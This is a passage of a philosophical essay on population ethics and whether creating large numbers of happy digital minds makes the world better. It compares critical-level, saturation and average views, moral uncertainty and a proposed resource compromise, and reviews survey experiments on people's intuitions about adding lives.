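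Arrhenius proved further theorems of this kind. In some, the unwelcome result is the very repugnant conclusion. In another, it is that, given some background population, creating many lives of suffering together with enough barely good ones is better than creating any number of excellent lives. These results are harder to accept than the repugnant conclusion, so a theory cannot avoid the problem just by accepting that conclusion. Greaves infers that choosing a theory of population appears to be a matter of choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

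Every theory on offer is therefore bound to produce some strange rankings. A critic who lists those of neutralists or totalists still has to argue that the principle they give up matters more than the one the critic's own side gives up. The theorems don't imply that all theories are equally bad. They also assume that one can rank populations independently of the options available, which Frick denies.

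### Extra weight and critical levels

Several theories compromise between the total view and person-affecting views. The most direct one counts both existing and possible individuals but gives existing ones more weight. Shulman and Bostrom mention that this view has wider appeal than a strict person-affecting one, since it leaves some reason to protect future generations from climate change.

For Humans Only to rank above Costly Minds, an existing person's well-being would have to count more than 600 times as much as a newcomer's, because in Costly Minds the humans lose 100 billion units and the digital minds enjoy 60,000 billion. Helpful Minds would rank above Joyful Minds at any weight over 300. These thresholds grow in proportion to the number of digital minds, so with 10 trillion they would be 6,000 and 3,000. A weight large enough to protect humans when there are a trillion digital minds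 therefore gives them little protection when there are a hundred trillion.

The weight also disappears once the minds exist, which leads to the same reversal as the necessitarian's hasty launch. With a weight of 400, a society planning its digital population would refuse to take 10 units from every human to give each mind one more. After the launch, the minds count as much as the humans, so the same transfer is an improvement.

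A second compromise uses the formula behind the neutral range but fixes *c*, the critical level, at a single value, which gives every pair of futures a definite ranking. Tarsney and Teruji Thomas point out that any positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, because adding lives with very low welfare then makes the world worse. The table compares extra weight, two critical levels and the average view. The first three columns are in billions of units.

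| Future | Existing people count 400 times as much | Critical level of 30 | Critical level of 70 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans Only | 320,000 | 500 | 100 | 80 |
| Content Minds | 380,000 | 30,500 | −9,900 | 60.2 |
| Joyful Minds | 410,000 | 60,500 | 20,100 | 89.9 |
| Costly Minds | 340,000 | 30,400 | −10,000 | 60.1 |
| Helpful Minds | 420,000 | 30,600 | −9,800 | 60.3 |

A critical level of 30 gives the same ranking as the total view. With a critical level of 70, Joyful Minds is still best, but Humans Only ranks above Helpful Minds, even though Helpful Minds is better for every human and gives a trillion newcomers lives worth living. The humans' welfare has little effect on the ranking at either level.

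A critical level of 30 also leaves a milder version of the repugnant conclusion, since more than 60.5 trillion minds at level 31 would be better than Joyful Minds. This is easier to accept, because a life at level 31 is presumably decent. The sadistic conclusion, which Thornley drew from neutral ranges starting above zero, is a worse problem. Adding lives between zero and 30 makes the world worse, so creating 100 billion minds at −60 would be better than creating a trillion at 20.

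### Value that runs out

MacAskill's own proposal starts from a comparison between two worlds with equally large populations. In the first, a vast number of very different individuals all have excellent lives. In the second, everyone is a copy of the best-off individual from the first. MacAskill thinks the first world is better, but standard theories imply that the second is. If only welfare levels and numbers count, raising everyone in the first world to the level of its best-off member is an improvement for them, and then replacing them with copies at that level makes the world no better or worse. On such a theory, a developer with fixed hardware should find the most efficient happy mind and run as many copies of it as possible.

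On the saturation view, every life or experience has a place in a space of possible kinds, with similar kinds close together. Forethought compares this space to a colour wheel with tiny lights above it. A happy mind sends current to the lights around its spot. Each further happy mind of the same kind brightens the spot by less, and the brightness never exceeds a maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness from happiness minus the brightness that suffering produces in the same way. In a simplified version with nine regions, *x* units of well-being in a region give a brightness of *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), so one unit gives 0.5 and three units give 0.75. On this version, a world of identical minds always has a value below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

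One way to apply this to the five futures is to treat human lives as one region and the digital minds, as near-copies, as another, with *x* as well-being in thousands of billions of units. Humans Only then scores 0.444, Costly Minds 1.395, Content Minds 1.428, Joyful Minds 1.433 and Helpful Minds 1.457. Helpful Minds comes first because the digital region is already nearly at its maximum value, so 10 more units for each human add more value than 30 more for each copy. Costly Minds still ranks far above Humans Only because it adds a second region while only slightly reducing the value of the human one. If the digital minds were instead divided evenly among a thousand unrelated kinds, they would contribute 56.6 at level 60 and 82.6 at level 90, and Joyful Minds would be best again.

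These numbers exaggerate how soon the view departs from the total view. MacAskill thinks value should grow almost in proportion to numbers until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions. If so, having a trillion minds already would barely reduce the value of adding another, and the view would rank the five futures as the total view does. It protects humans only against complete replacement, because a future without any lives like ours would leave part of the wheel dark. A small human population might light that part nearly as well as a large one, as with Shiller's token communities.

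Neutralists would find the view's recommendations for digital minds especially foreign. In a follow-up post answering readers (*The Saturation View*), MacAskill suggests that a future of joyful and diverse but human-inspired lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it contained no alien or artificial forms of life. On this view, there is reason to deliberately create new kinds of minds, as well as happy ones.

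The view blocks the repugnant conclusion by assuming that lives or experiences barely worth having can light only a limited part of the wheel. No number of minds at level 1 could match Joyful Minds, provided the minds in Joyful Minds were varied enough. Forethought offers some independent support for this assumption, such as the idea that creative insight has no barely pleasant form. But it also acknowledges in the draft that it makes the assumption partly to get the desired result.

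Thornley objects that moving from a world of best-off copies to a varied one makes some individuals worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that few of us would choose to relive our single best moment forever, even if we never grew bored of it, and that on a utilitarian outlook the boundary between one life and another has no deep moral importance. He adds that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also accept that the world can improve without anyone benefiting. This reply may persuade people who already think of well-being impersonally, but someone drawn to a person-affecting view thinks the boundary between lives matters a great deal and so has no reason to be persuaded.

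Suffering causes more trouble for MacAskill's view. If suffering also saturates, so that each additional instance of a similar kind counts for less, then in a world that already contains a vast amount of it, adding any quantity of very similar suffering can be an improvement as long as one barely happy life of a new kind comes with it. Copying would make this a real danger, since the same tormented program could run on billions of machines. If MacAskill instead let suffering add up without limit, fanaticism would return, because a tiny chance of a sufficiently bad outcome would override everything else. He regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view, but argues that every theory with a limit on badness has a similar problem.

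### The rest of the world counts

Some people might hope to avoid the total view's emphasis on population size by ranking populations by their average welfare, or by giving extra lives diminishing value whatever those lives are like. On the average view, even Helpful Minds is worse than Humans Only. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) argue in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that neither approach avoids this emphasis once we include everyone else who has ever lived.

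Suppose a choice leaves a background population of *Z* individuals unaffected, with an average level of *c*. Adding *n* individuals at level *w* changes the overall average by

*n*(*w* − *c*) ÷ (*Z* + *n*).

If *Z* is enormous compared with *n*, the denominator is practically the same whichever option we choose. Ranking options by the average then amounts to ranking them by *n*(*w* − *c*), so the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level, *c*, is the average well-being of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for "variable value" views, on which the average counts for more in a larger population, but only up to a limit. Various egalitarian views come to behave like views that add up well-being with extra weight for the worse off.

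The five futures include only humans and digital minds, but animals have well-being too. For mammals alone, the 2020 preprint of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* assumes that 100 billion were alive at any time over the past 66 million years and that a tenth of them were replaced each year. That makes about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past lives. If their average well-being was zero, including about 3.4 billion of them is enough for the average view to rank all four digital futures above Humans Only. Including all of them makes the average view rank the five futures in the same order as the total view.

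Wild animals mostly die young, so their average welfare is probably close to zero and may well be slightly negative. If it is negative, the average view implies that adding digital minds with lives slightly worse than nothing could improve the world, provided they were less badly off than the animals. If the background population instead consists mainly of members of advanced alien civilisations, nobody can say what the average is.

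A defender of the average view could ignore everyone our actions cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better, and that two people who follow the rule at different times can together choose a future that both rank below another available one. The defender could also count simple animals for less. But even after weighting mammals by brain cells and lifespan, Tarsney and Thomas estimate a background population equivalent to about 23 trillion present-day humans, which is still more than enough for their argument.

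The finding doesn't apply to necessitarians and presentists, whose rankings depend on who exists and not just on how many live at each level. It does undermine a popular alternative for people who dislike both neutrality and the total view. The saturation view is less vulnerable to it because it holds that only similar lives affect one another's value. But a reader of MacAskill's post raises a comparable worry that in an infinite and varied universe, every kind of happy life might already exist in unlimited numbers, so creating another would add nothing. MacAskill's draft allows for an infinitesimal gain in such cases, which leaves only an extremely weak reason to act.

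### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

Given the many objections to each view, it would be reasonable to remain unsure which is correct. One way to choose under this uncertainty is to multiply each option's value according to each theory by the probability that the theory is true, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest sum. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017) that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method pushes us towards the options that rank highest on the total and critical-level views, even if we think those views are unlikely.

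The choice between Humans Only and Costly Minds shows why. A necessitarian sees a loss of 100 billion units in Costly Minds, and a totalist sees a gain of 59,900 billion. If *p* is the probability that the total view is true, and necessitarianism is the only alternative, Costly Minds has the higher expected value when

*p* × 59,900 > (1 − *p*) × 100,

that is, when *p* is above one in 600. With 10 trillion digital minds, one in 6,000 is enough. A person who was 99% sure that adding happy minds is neutral would have to vote for making every living human worse off.

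The calculation assumes that a unit of well-being matters equally on both theories. There is no obvious reason to assume this, since the theories differ on what matters. One could instead give each theory equal influence by treating the gap between its best and worst futures as the same size. For the totalist that gap is 90,000 billion units, from Humans Only to Joyful Minds, and for the necessitarian it is 200 billion, from Costly Minds to Helpful Minds. On this scale Costly Minds wins only if the total view is at least 43% likely, and multiplying the number of minds barely changes that threshold.

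Large numbers also strengthen theories that oppose the total view. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to the total view, 20% to a critical level of 100, and 70% to necessitarianism. Each new mind at level 60 then adds 6 expected units through the total view and subtracts 8 through the critical level, so a plan looks worse the more minds it includes. With enough minds, the theories that count every new life outweigh necessitarianism's neutrality, and whether creating the minds looks good or bad depends on how we divide our confidence among those theories.

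Shulman and Bostrom note that, depending on how we handle moral uncertainty, we might have to devote everything to super-beneficiaries even if we doubt that this is the best use of resources. They find it more plausible that we should reserve something for existing humans even if we think it would probably be better not to.

### Testing the 0.01% compromise

They support this by comparing three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, B gives all of them to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B for a totalist, and suggest that it may be at least 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective. If so, everyone should want to make A and B less likely and C more likely.

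The totalist figure is accurate if well-being grows in proportion to resources, and it changes little under very different assumptions. If returns diminish, the last 0.01% matters even less. If well-being grew with the square of resources, C would still be 99.98% as good as B. The absolute loss can still be very large. If the resources could support the 10³⁸ simulated minds that Bostrom estimated for one supercluster of galaxies, reserving the humans' share would mean about 10³⁴ fewer lives. A totalist who could be certain of getting B would see no reason to accept that loss.

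The human figure is much less secure. Shulman and Bostrom base it on the "astronomical wealth" that digital minds would make possible. Humans get one ten-thousandth of total resources, which matches what humanity has today only if the total is 10,000 times greater than now. If it were only 1,000 times greater, people would have a tenth of their present wealth. Above the break-even point, the figure depends on how much people gain from getting richer.

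If nobody can benefit from more than 1,000 times today's average wealth and the human population stays the same, C is as good for humans as A once total resources reach 10 million times their present level. Suppose instead that people's well-being starts at 80 and rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in wealth. C then always leaves them four increases behind A. If resources grow ten-billion-fold and each increase adds 2 units, people reach 92 under C and 100 under A, so C is 92% as good for them. If each increase adds 5 units, they reach 110 under C and 130 under A, so C is 85% as good.

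If people's gains keep pace with their resources, the estimate no longer holds, and C is worth only about 0.01% of A. This is plausible because Shulman and Bostrom expect nearly proportional returns when a digital mind spends more on hardware to run faster, at least at low speeds, and humans who became digital might gain in the same way. C is therefore a poor offer for humans who could become super-beneficiaries, though a generous one for those who will be satisfied with ordinary luxury.

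Even so, the case for C doesn't depend on the figure being exactly 90%. If the alternative to C is a gamble between A and B, someone who cares only about humans, and for whom C is 90% as good as A and B is worth nothing, should prefer C unless the chance of A is above 90%. A totalist should prefer C unless the chance of B is above 99.99%. Both sides gain from C whenever the chance of A is between 0.01% and 90%. If C were only 50% as good as A for humans, the upper limit would fall to 50%, which still leaves plenty of room for a deal. With proportional gains, there would be practically no room for one.

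C can closely resemble Costly Minds. On a hard view, society must not choose such a future when it could safely have Humans Only. Hard neutralists have a reason to accept the bargain only if they fear ending up with something worse or doubt their own theory. Shulman and Bostrom would include strong measures to prevent miserable digital minds in the compromise, since both sides want to avoid creating such minds even if that leaves humans somewhat worse off.

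The larger problem is making the arrangement last. Once the super-beneficiaries exist, totalists will want to reassign the humans' 0.01% for the same reason they wanted the rest. Presentists will want to as well, because they will now count the interests of the new minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of well-off digital minds who are motivated to uphold the rules. They propose asking whether we would accept similar rules among humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by feeding garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit reproduction, and if people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would stop anyone from winning elections by cloning themselves. Similar limits on digital minds that can reproduce as easily need not be discriminatory.

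Designing the minds to agree is more delicate, since we would probably object to genetically engineering children to defer to their elders. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer must give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to chance, and that careful design might spare the mind inner conflict, though they don't claim to have settled the question. If nobody can design such minds acceptably, neutralists can decline to create them, because on their view this loses nothing of moral weight. For a totalist, not creating them would give up nearly all the value of the future to avoid a wrong at its start.

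## What people judge when they are asked

Broome calls neutrality "our commonest intuition", and his opponents often reject a view because they find its conclusions incredible. Both sides are partly making claims about what people think. Philosophers made such claims for decades before economists and psychologists began to test them.

### Adding one happy person

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test. It reports nine online experiments with American participants. In two of them, participants imagined adding one person to a world in which everyone lived at level 0, on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to 100 (the best bliss imaginable). They rated the new world from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The first had 157 participants and the second 369. In the second, the starting world was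 either empty or held 10 billion people. The table gives the average ratings.

| World before the addition | Newcomer at 100 | Newcomer at 0 | Newcomer at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people at level 0 | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Empty | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion people at level 0 | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought that a happy newcomer made the world better by about as much as an unhappy one made it worse. That goes against both the neutrality intuition and the procreation asymmetry. Participants were willing to answer that nothing had changed, since they rated a newcomer at level 0 in the crowded world almost exactly at the midpoint. So they don't seem to have reported a difference simply because the question invited one.

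Neutralists can still resist these findings. We cannot tell from an average how many individuals are neutral. The average of 4.74 in the crowded world (standard deviation 1.08) would fit a group in which two-thirds chose "equally good" and the rest chose 6 or 7, though it would also fit many others. The newcomer was also as happy as anyone could be, and Broome allows that a neutral range might have an upper limit. Someone could therefore welcome a life at 100 and still be neutral about a digital mind at 60.

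The scale's midpoint, "equally good", is also a problem because it is the reading of neutrality that Broome showed to be contradictory, and the scale didn't let participants answer that two worlds cannot be ranked. In the second experiment, participants could say that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, and only seven did. But that option suits someone who is confused better than someone who has thought about incomparability.

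### Newcomers below the average

Adding a newcomer at 100 to a world where everyone else is at 0 raises the average, so people could have given these answers because they value happy lives or because they value a high average. In Content Minds, the newcomers live at 60 and the humans at 80, so adding them lowers the average. Caviola and colleagues tested a case closer to this one. They asked 482 participants to compare 1,000 people at level 100 with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at level 10, 50 or 90, who lived too far away for the two groups ever to meet. Ratings above 4 favoured the larger population.

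Participants leaned against adding people with good lives unless the newcomers were nearly as happy as everyone else. When asked to follow their gut reaction, they gave average ratings of 2.71 for newcomers at a happiness level of 10, 3.11 at 50 and 4.17 at 90. Reflection weakened this preference, and the averages rose to 3.39, 3.86 and 4.48 when participants were asked to think hard. Yet when asked in general terms about happy people coming into existence below the average level, the same participants, on average, rated this as good (4.85, where 4 meant neither good nor bad). More than a quarter contradicted themselves in this way.

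People who see Humans Only and Content Minds side by side might prefer Humans Only, while people asked whether it is good to add happy minds might say yes, and neither answer is neutral. Even averages close to 4 are poor evidence of neutrality, because opposite views can cancel out. Across all conditions at level 50, including those with unhappy populations, 30% of participants gave the strongest possible answer in favour of the better average, and 10% gave the strongest possible answer in favour of the better total.

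### Happiness against suffering

In three other experiments, participants judged what share of a population would have to be happy for it to be better that the population existed. In the first, 474 participants imagined happy people who constantly felt as if they were falling in love, and unhappy people who felt as if they were being tortured. Those who judged a population said about 76% of people would have to be happy, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Others judged how much of each person's life had to be happy and gave almost the same figure, 75%.

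Among 356 new participants, the required share was 72% when both states were extreme and 65% when both were mild. Suffering may have seemed more intense to them than happiness, so the researchers told 278 others that the good and bad experiences were equally strong, and that an hour of one would cancel out an hour of the other. The average was still 62%, but the most common answer was 51%, so many of these participants gave suffering little or no extra weight.

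These figures are far from the view that happiness can never make up for misery. Suppose again that one in every hundred digital minds in Content Minds lives at −60 and the rest at 60. This population has 99 happy minds for each unhappy one, so it would easily pass a test that requires three.

In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that participants required more happiness before they would push a button to create a population than before they would call it good. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* puts the average for the button at roughly 100 happy people per unhappy one. The mixed digital population would fall just short of that ratio. The Center campaigns for a focus on suffering, and Caviola and colleagues caution that differences in wording may explain some of the gap between the two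 answers. But the direction of the gap fits an older pilot by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, in which all 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough.

Someone can therefore think a world is better because it has happy inhabitants and still be unwilling to create it. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may see creating a happy person as admirable but not required, though they did not test this. If they are right, a person who says we needn't create happy people might sound like a neutralist while agreeing with totalists about value.

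### A couple and their third child

In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019, published in a journal in 2020), Spears had participants read about a couple with two children who were unsure whether to have a third. Participants then judged whether various facts counted morally in favour of having the child, counted against it or were irrelevant. One fact was that the child's life would be especially good and happy, and another was that it would be especially bad.

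Among 232 participants, 74% thought both facts mattered, and only 12.5% gave the answer that matches the procreation asymmetry. In a second group of 186, the figures were 75% and 15%. Spears concludes that few people share the asymmetry in its strict form, though some of his results suggest that a bad life may count more heavily than a good one.

His next experiment gives neutralists more support. Each of 426 participants learned how well the child's life would go, on a scale from 0 to 10, and judged whether this counted for or against having the child. Each step up the scale raised the share who said "in favour" by about five percentage points. But Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, estimates from the graphs that at most about 47% chose that answer even for the best possible life.

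The wording may explain some of the difference. In the first experiment, the neutral option was that the fact is "ethically irrelevant". In the ladder experiment, the option added that the fact might still matter to the couple for non-moral reasons, so it matched the view of people who thought a child's happiness was a good but non-moral reason to have the child.

Aaron also argues that the questions could make people who accept the asymmetry look as if they reject it. The couple is undecided, perhaps because they fear that the child will be ill or unhappy. Learning that it will be happy removes that worry, so it is relevant even if happiness itself gives them no reason to have the child. Or the child's happiness might make up for the bad things in its life, which would justify having it without giving a reason to have it. Pummer's permitting reasons work this way, but the survey offered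 no answer that matched his view. A happy child might also please its family. Spears had tried to exclude this by telling half of 264 further participants that everyone else would be equally well off either way, and this did not change their answers. Aaron replies that the couple might not know this.

Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, answers that an intuition is supposed to come before theory. If it takes so many distinctions to find the asymmetry in people's answers, the asymmetry may be a scholarly proposition that philosophers have mistaken for common sense. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on the asymmetry's popularity. But Aaron's point about permitting reasons also limits what Spears can claim, because people who say that a happy life "counts in favour" of having a child may just mean that it makes having the child all right. The experiments show that most people think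 a child's happiness matters to the decision, but they don't show how.

### Is it really about scarcity?

If people are not neutral about happy lives in themselves, they may seem neutral for some other reason, such as a fear that the world is already overpopulated. Broome rejects that explanation because people already alive use up resources too.

His reply overlooks that a newborn needs two decades of care before she contributes much, whereas a 30-year-old saved from a road accident has already had hers. Scarcity could therefore count against births more than against rescues. Broome could answer that health services also spend heavily on people who will never work again, and almost nobody thinks this should stop. That is a good answer, but people may support this spending because they think patients have a claim to care, not because they have compared the patients' well-being with what the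 care costs everyone else. Broome's argument shows that scarcity cannot justify treating existing and new lives so differently if well-being is all that matters, but scarcity may still help produce the intuition.

Experiments suggest that concern about overcrowding does play a part. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 participants to choose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other, and equally happy or equally unhappy. They stipulated that neither would have problems with resources or overpopulation, and excluded people who did not accept this. Participants answered on a scale where 7 was a strong preference for the larger civilisation. When both civilisations were happy, ratings averaged 5.12 for a choice between 1,000 and 10,000 people, 4.33 between 1 million and 10 million, and 3.71 between 1 billion and 10 billion. At the largest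 size, participants on average preferred the smaller civilisation. Several still mentioned overcrowding in their comments.

The same participants also judged civilisations whose members lived at level 0, and their average ratings fell similarly as population size grew, from 4.65 to 3.98 to 3.48. Since these lives were not happy, much of the decline must reflect a dislike of very large populations rather than a belief that happiness stops counting. The preference for fewer unhappy people, by contrast, grew with population size.

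Another possible source is that people answer an easier question. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a population as if it were a single life, by asking how good it would be to live it. The answer to that question doesn't depend on the number of inhabitants. This would explain why participants cared so much about averages, and why they required the same share of happiness in a population as in a life. It could also make Narveson's slogan attractive, since the existence of a trillion others doesn't make anyone's own life feel better.

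### From births to artificial minds

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people whether creating happy artificial minds makes the world better. Caviola and Saad asked experts to forecast how many digital minds there will be and how they will fare, not whether creating them would be good. A survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, included a closer question. About 47% disagreed, and 22% agreed, that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. Someone who isn't neutral about creating happy digital minds might still disagree because she doubts that machines can have experiences or expects digital minds to be rare. In a representative survey of American adults in 2023, 69% supported banning sentient AI, but a ban may appeal to people who fear for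 humans or for the machines.

Some judgements about human births apply to digital minds better than others. In Spears's first experiment, 67% of women and 84% of men said that both the good life and the bad life mattered. Spears did not set out to explain this gap, but he mentions that women bear most of the burdens of having children and that the regulation of fertility is politically contested. Neither consideration applies to a developer deciding whether to create digital minds on idle machines, so any neutrality that comes from sympathy with reluctant parents should disappear. The experiments with worlds of people at level 0 apply more easily because they don't mention parents or pregnancy.

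Other features of digital minds may make people less welcoming. Participants no longer favored the larger happy population when choosing between 1 billion and 10 billion people, and Content Minds would add a trillion. Many people would probably imagine the minds competing with them for jobs and electricity, even if told that the machines were spare. An experiment could separate these influences by describing the same well-being in humans and in software, and by asking separately whether the world would be better with the added minds and whether it would be wrong to leave the machines idle.

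### Does agreement count as evidence?

If a careful survey found that most people are neutral, their agreement would be evidence for neutrality only if their judgments depended on whether neutrality is true. Witnesses who agree because they all heard the same rumour don't corroborate one another. The same goes for people who are neutral because they imagine overcrowding or ask how it would feel to live in each world.

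A majority can also share an intuition that few would defend. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable, at −100, with the same people plus 1,000 others at −90. On average, participants preferred the larger population, apparently because its average welfare was higher. But when asked in general terms, they said that adding such people was bad. Nearly all philosophers would trust the general answer, so they already distinguish between intuitions by something other than popularity.

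Spears proposes such a test, borrowed from the psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene argues that quick moral reactions are reliable only where evolution, culture or experience has trained them, so we should rely on deliberate reasoning in unfamiliar cases. Population ethics is unfamiliar, and creating digital minds is even more so. Spears found that people who solved tricky arithmetic puzzles were somewhat less drawn to the asymmetry. People who had just attempted some were too, though that effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

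The test is weaker evidence against neutrality than it looks. People who are good at arithmetic may find it natural to add up well-being, but that would not make adding correct. The feeling that a world with one more happy person is obviously better is just as quick, so Greene's principle applies to it too. When Caviola and colleagues asked participants to reflect, the answers moved towards the total view but did not reach it in most comparisons.

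The surveys do undermine the assumption that "we" find the asymmetry intuitive. Aaron points out that several defences of the asymmetry take its intuitiveness for granted and only try to fit it into a consistent theory. Those defences lose much of their support if most people do not find it intuitive. Frick's argument from conditional reasons is less vulnerable, because critics would still have to answer its steps even if nobody shared the intuition.
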